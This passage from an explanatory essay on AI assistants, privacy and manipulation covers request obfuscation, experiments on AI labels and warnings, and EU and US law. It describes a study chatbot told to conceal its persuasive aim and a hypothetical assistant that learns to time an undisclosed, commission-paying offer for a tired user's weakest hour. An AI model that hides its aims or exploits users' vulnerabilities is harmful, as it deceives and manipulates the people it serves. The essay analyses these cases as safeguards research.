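Unlike a rewritten forum post, a rewritten request to an assistant has to produce a useful answer as well as make sense. *PromptPET* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that changes requests on the user's computer before a chatbot receives them. It finds revealing phrases and estimates how much the answer depends on each. It can then delete a phrase, generalise it, replace it with something similar, or keep it and add a decoy. For example, if someone asks for a therapist, the tool might add a request for a dentist, tell the chatbot to answer the two requests separately, and discard the answer about dentists.

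On 2,182 real requests, the tool raised a privacy score from 0.21 to 0.78 and lowered the usefulness of the answers from 0.90 to 0.75, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Usefulness started below 1 because a chatbot's answers vary even when the request stays the same. With the tool, about 9% of requests scored below 0.5 for usefulness and 19% for privacy. The tool added about 12 seconds to a typical request.

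The privacy score may overstate how well decoys protect users. It compares the user's true interest with the average of the related interests that the chatbot's provider infers. Adding a dentist as a decoy to a request about a therapist shifts that average, but the therapist is still in the request, and a company could record both. Decoys made up 85% of the tool's choices, so this problem affects much of the result.

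Yang and colleagues also tested only single requests and an attacker who did not adapt. They did not consider a provider that compares requests over time, which could notice that Hanna's real interests recurred while the random decoys kept changing, a weakness TrackMeNot shared.

### One request written two ways

Suppose Hanna writes to her assistant: "I teach in Graz and have treatment at the clinic by the tram depot every Thursday at four. Where nearby can I have dinner afterwards? I'm allergic to shellfish." A more general version would be "Where in Graz can I have dinner at about six on a weekday? I don't eat seafood."

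| Plain request | General version | What it hides | Help she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She teaches | left out | her job | none |
| Treatment every Thursday at four | a weekday at about six | her treatment and weekly habit | the assistant can't check Thursday opening hours or allow for a late finish |
| Near the tram depot | in Graz | where the clinic is | the restaurant may be a tram ride away |
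| Allergic to shellfish | doesn't eat seafood | her allergy | she misses fish she could eat, and gets no warning about shared frying oil |

Leaving out Hanna's job doesn't make the answer worse, because the assistant never needed it. Each of the other changes makes the answer a little worse. She could make up for some of this by asking for twenty restaurants across the city and choosing one herself, but she wanted the assistant to do that work. Hiding the allergy is a bad idea, since a mistake could make her ill.

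Her question about the tablet and grapefruit is harder to generalise, because the answer depends on the tablet's name, which is also the sensitive detail. If she asks whether grapefruit is safe with medicines in general, the assistant can only tell her that it depends on the medicine. She could ask about ten medicines, including her own, and get a full answer. But she would have to use the same ten each time she asked, or hers would stand out as the one that kept appearing.

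Rewriting a request also can't hide what the assistant can already read in Hanna's calendar. Obfuscation is more useful against outsiders, who often need only some of her information. A weather service can work with her city without knowing her street, and a restaurant needs to know about her allergy but not the clinic. An assistant running entirely on her own device could keep the full record and send each service only what it needed.

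The studies described here measured whether attackers could identify people or infer their traits, not whether obfuscation made anyone harder to influence. Obfuscation could hide the details an advertiser needs to tailor an offer, but it could not hide them from the assistant that plans Hanna's Thursdays, because the assistant needs the true time and place of her appointment.

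## Warnings to users and legal bans on manipulation

Warnings and laws are meant to limit what an assistant can achieve with its knowledge of a user, not to remove that knowledge. A warning may make the user more alert to persuasion, and a law can forbid a company from exploiting what its assistant has learned.

### An AI label and a notice of intent

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether labelling a chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position. They took the issues and the chatbot's instructions from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing issues on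 which AI had been relatively persuasive.

Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the survey page showed them different notices:

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no detectable difference, probably because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI.

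The fuller notice named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including an instruction to hide its aim. People had to keep the notice open for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the warning during the chat. People who saw this notice looked harder for flaws in the arguments but did not cut the conversation short. The chatbot still shifted their views by about six points.

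Part of the drop may come from underreporting, because people who know that a chatbot is meant to change their minds may not want to admit that it did. The researchers also caution that the notice may lose its effect once people have seen it many times.

### Warnings that don't reveal a particular aim

A more general warning can also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which a chatbot tried to change people's political views. Some participants first read a short text explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), an average reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

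In the second experiment, one group received the general warning and also learned which side the chatbot would take. This reduced the change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. Both estimates are imprecise, so the extra detail might still help. But if a general warning works nearly as well, someone other than the company behind the chatbot could give it.

Training may offer similar protection. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial in which people act as a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies that people would prefer. The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to this tutorial or a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them by any means, or promoted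 certain hotels as "Featured" while helping them book.

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half the people without it had been persuaded, about 37% would have been persuaded with it. The confidence interval ran from 4% to 65%, so the true effect could be very small or much larger. Participants also knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

Persuasion became less successful in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people resist persuasion whether or not it is honest. That would harm Hanna if she started ignoring good advice about trains. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they tested only chatbots meant to persuade, so they could not tell whether warned people also reject neutral advice.

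### When the company has a reason to stay silent

In the British experiment, the researchers supplied the notice, while the chatbot had instructions to conceal its goal. A company that profits from steering its users has the same incentive to conceal that goal. Disclosure could also damage its reputation, since people who saw the full notice found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a notice can mislead because it depends on what the company reports, so they argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit.

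An auditor could compare a notice with the assistant's written instructions, but an assistant may steer people without being told to. If engineers rewarded it for completed sales, it could learn that Hanna tends to say yes late on Thursdays, even if its instructions were only to be helpful. A useful notice would have to state what the company trained the assistant to achieve, who pays for its recommendations and which of Hanna's data affected their timing.

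A school, a consumer group or a phone maker could give a general warning without the company's cooperation, but could not tell Hanna that tonight's offer was timed for her. None of the three studies tested warnings against an assistant that uses a long record of someone's habits, and all of them gave the warning or training shortly before the persuasion attempt. A warning that Hanna read months ago may not help her much at the end of a tiring day.

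### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act also bans some forms of manipulation outright. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, these bans have been in place since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulative techniques. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which an authority must establish:

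- Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

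Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but an authority does not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

Neither ban requires proof that anyone intended to manipulate. A ban can apply even if the AI system learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from the rewards it received. The guidelines make an exception for incidental behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

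The Act does not define significant harm. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, it includes physical, psychological and financial harm, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it builds up, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because these are the Act's highest fines, the Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

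### An expensive offer at a weak moment

Suppose Hanna's assistant has detected that she usually accepts its suggestions after ten on Thursday nights, when her treatment has left her tired. A furniture shop pays the assistant's provider a commission. At 10:15 one Thursday night, the assistant offers her an armchair for €1,200. It describes the chair and states the price accurately, but doesn't disclose the commission or why it chose that time.

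The provider has clearly put an AI system on the market. The offer also resembles an example in the guidelines that the European Commission classes as manipulation, in which a system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The provider might reply that it sends offers in the evening because people have time to read them then. An authority would then need the assistant's notes, or the model that schedules its offers, to show that the system had picked the hour when Hanna was most likely to give in.

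It is harder to show that the timing distorted Hanna's decision, since she may usually shop at ten anyway. The best evidence would be a randomised test of the same offer at different hours, which the provider is best placed to run. The law requires less, because an aim to distort behaviour can be enough and the effect need only be likely. But the guidelines still require a plausible causal link and more than a minor influence.

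The case would probably fail because one armchair that Hanna can afford is unlikely to count as significant financial harm, especially as EU law usually lets people return online purchases within 14 days. A series of such sales that left her in debt might qualify, because cumulative effects count under the guidelines. The number of people affected also matters, but the harm to each individual must be significant. A company that took €30 from each of a million tired users might therefore escape the ban.

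Article 5(1)(b) does not cover ordinary tiredness. The guidelines exclude even loneliness because anyone can experience it, although exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) could apply if Hanna's illness amounted to a disability, or if she was heavily in debt, and the assistant exploited that. An authority would still have to show significant harm.

There is little enforcement to learn from. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) describes a case unrelated to the manipulation of consumers. If that was the first test, it suggests that no prominent case under these two bans came earlier, though a national authority could be investigating one privately. On 2 August, the Commission gained its own powers over AI models, which are separate from the Article 5 bans. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block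 market access*, reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Existing consumer law may suit the armchair case better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make consumers take decisions they would not otherwise have taken. It does not require significant harm, and a trader can break the rules even with accurate information if it is presented misleadingly.

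However, the directive usually judges a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. An offer timed for Hanna's worst hour might have no effect on the average consumer. For this reason, the AI Act guidelines let authorities consider the effect on a specific person when the manipulation is highly tailored.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) analyses its main articles:

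| Article | What it would do | How it might apply to the armchair |
|---|---|---|
| 5(3) | count circumstances grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment as a source of vulnerability | serious illness might qualify, but ordinary tiredness probably would not |
| 10 | ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers | could apply if hiding the reason for the timing counts as manipulation |
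| 12 | ban adverts targeted through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health | could apply if the assistant used her treatment to time the offer, but not if it used only her past purchases |

Article 12 would also ban profiling-based adverts aimed at people the trader knows with reasonable certainty are minors. In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposed article does not include it. The wider ban would have addressed the armchair offer most directly, since the assistant could learn Hanna's weak hour without any health data.

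The proposal is not yet law. When the blog published its analysis in mid-November, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border breaches.

Critics disagree about how much the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would achieve. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome its recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable, but say its protection against AI agents and personalised prices needs further study. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal still leaves users too much of the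 work of protecting themselves.

### Data protection and the sale of location data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply before anyone manipulates Hanna. A company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. If Hanna connected her calendar so that the assistant could plan her week, using it to find the best moment to sell furniture to her serves a different purpose. The provider would probably need her consent for that.

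The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's behaviour, location or movements. The regulation does not ban profiling in general, but if a person objects to its use for direct marketing, the company must stop using it for that purpose.

Health data has stronger protection, and a company would normally need explicit consent to use it for marketing. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. The case concerned publishing the name of someone's partner, which could reveal that person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, "K., 3rd floor" could become health data once the assistant uses it to infer that Hanna is having treatment.

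These rules don't require proof that an offer changed anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm, the two hardest things to prove in an Article 5 case. Their weak point is consent, because Hanna might agree to "personalised offers" while setting up the assistant without realising that this included choosing the hour at which she was most likely to give in. Consent has to be informed, so she could argue that hers was invalid, but she would first have to find out what the assistant was doing.

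The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has instead used its power against unfair practices to pursue individual data brokers. In January 2024 it announced an order banning the broker X-Mode from selling or sharing sensitive location data, such as visits to medical clinics. A year later it finalised orders against two more companies, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla.

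Some states have gone further by banning the sale of precise location data. Maryland's ban, which also covers other sensitive data, took effect in October 2025, and Oregon's followed in January 2026. Both laws count location data as precise if it places someone within a radius of 1,750 feet (about 530 metres), an area of about 0.9 square kilometres. The phone masts in the 2010 study of predictability covered about three square kilometres each on average. Some mast records might therefore be too coarse for the bans to cover, which would let data brokers sell them even though a few points from such records can single out most people.

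A ban on selling data also leaves the original collector with its data. It could stop a furniture shop from buying records of Hanna's movements, but an assistant that already had those records could still use them to time the shop's offer.

### Regulating use or limiting collection

The case for regulating how assistants use personal data is that the same record can help or harm. Hanna's assistant needs her Thursday appointment to plan dinner, but it could also use that entry to sell her an armchair when she gets home. A rule against manipulation would let her keep the dinner planning. It could also cover false claims that sway almost everyone and work without personal data.

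The main objection is that misuse is hard to detect. An outsider sees a reasonable offer at a quarter past ten but can't see the reason for its timing, which is stored on the company's servers. Hanna wouldn't know to complain about something she hadn't noticed. The company or a new owner could also change the policy while the data remained available.

Limiting collection and retention avoids this problem, because nobody can misuse a record that doesn't exist. It also protects against thieves and buyers who re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case against Meta, that a platform may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on the period or type of data.

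Short retention could prevent some habits from becoming visible. If a company kept only seven days of location data, the data would cover one Thursday at a time, which could not show a weekly pattern. The company would also have to delete anything it had derived from the data, because a note that Hanna gives in after ten on Thursdays is as useful to a salesperson as the months of records behind it.

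Limits on data collection can make an assistant much less useful without making it much less persuasive. A recurring calendar entry reveals a habit, but without it the assistant can't plan around the appointment. The European Commission warns that more personal data increases the risk of harmful manipulation. This is plausible, but in the largest political experiments, personal data added less than half a point to the effect of a conversation. If that also holds for assistants, collection limits would do more for users' privacy than for their resistance to persuasion.

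Limiting how long a company keeps data can also make it harder to enforce limits on how the company uses it. An authority investigating the armchair offer would need to know when the assistant sent it, what data it consulted and what the shop paid. If the company had deleted all of this after a week, it would have removed the risk of later misuse but also destroyed the evidence. A law could require the company to delete old location data but keep a log of its commercial offers and the types of data behind each one. The log would still contain some private information, but far less than a record of Hanna's movements over months.
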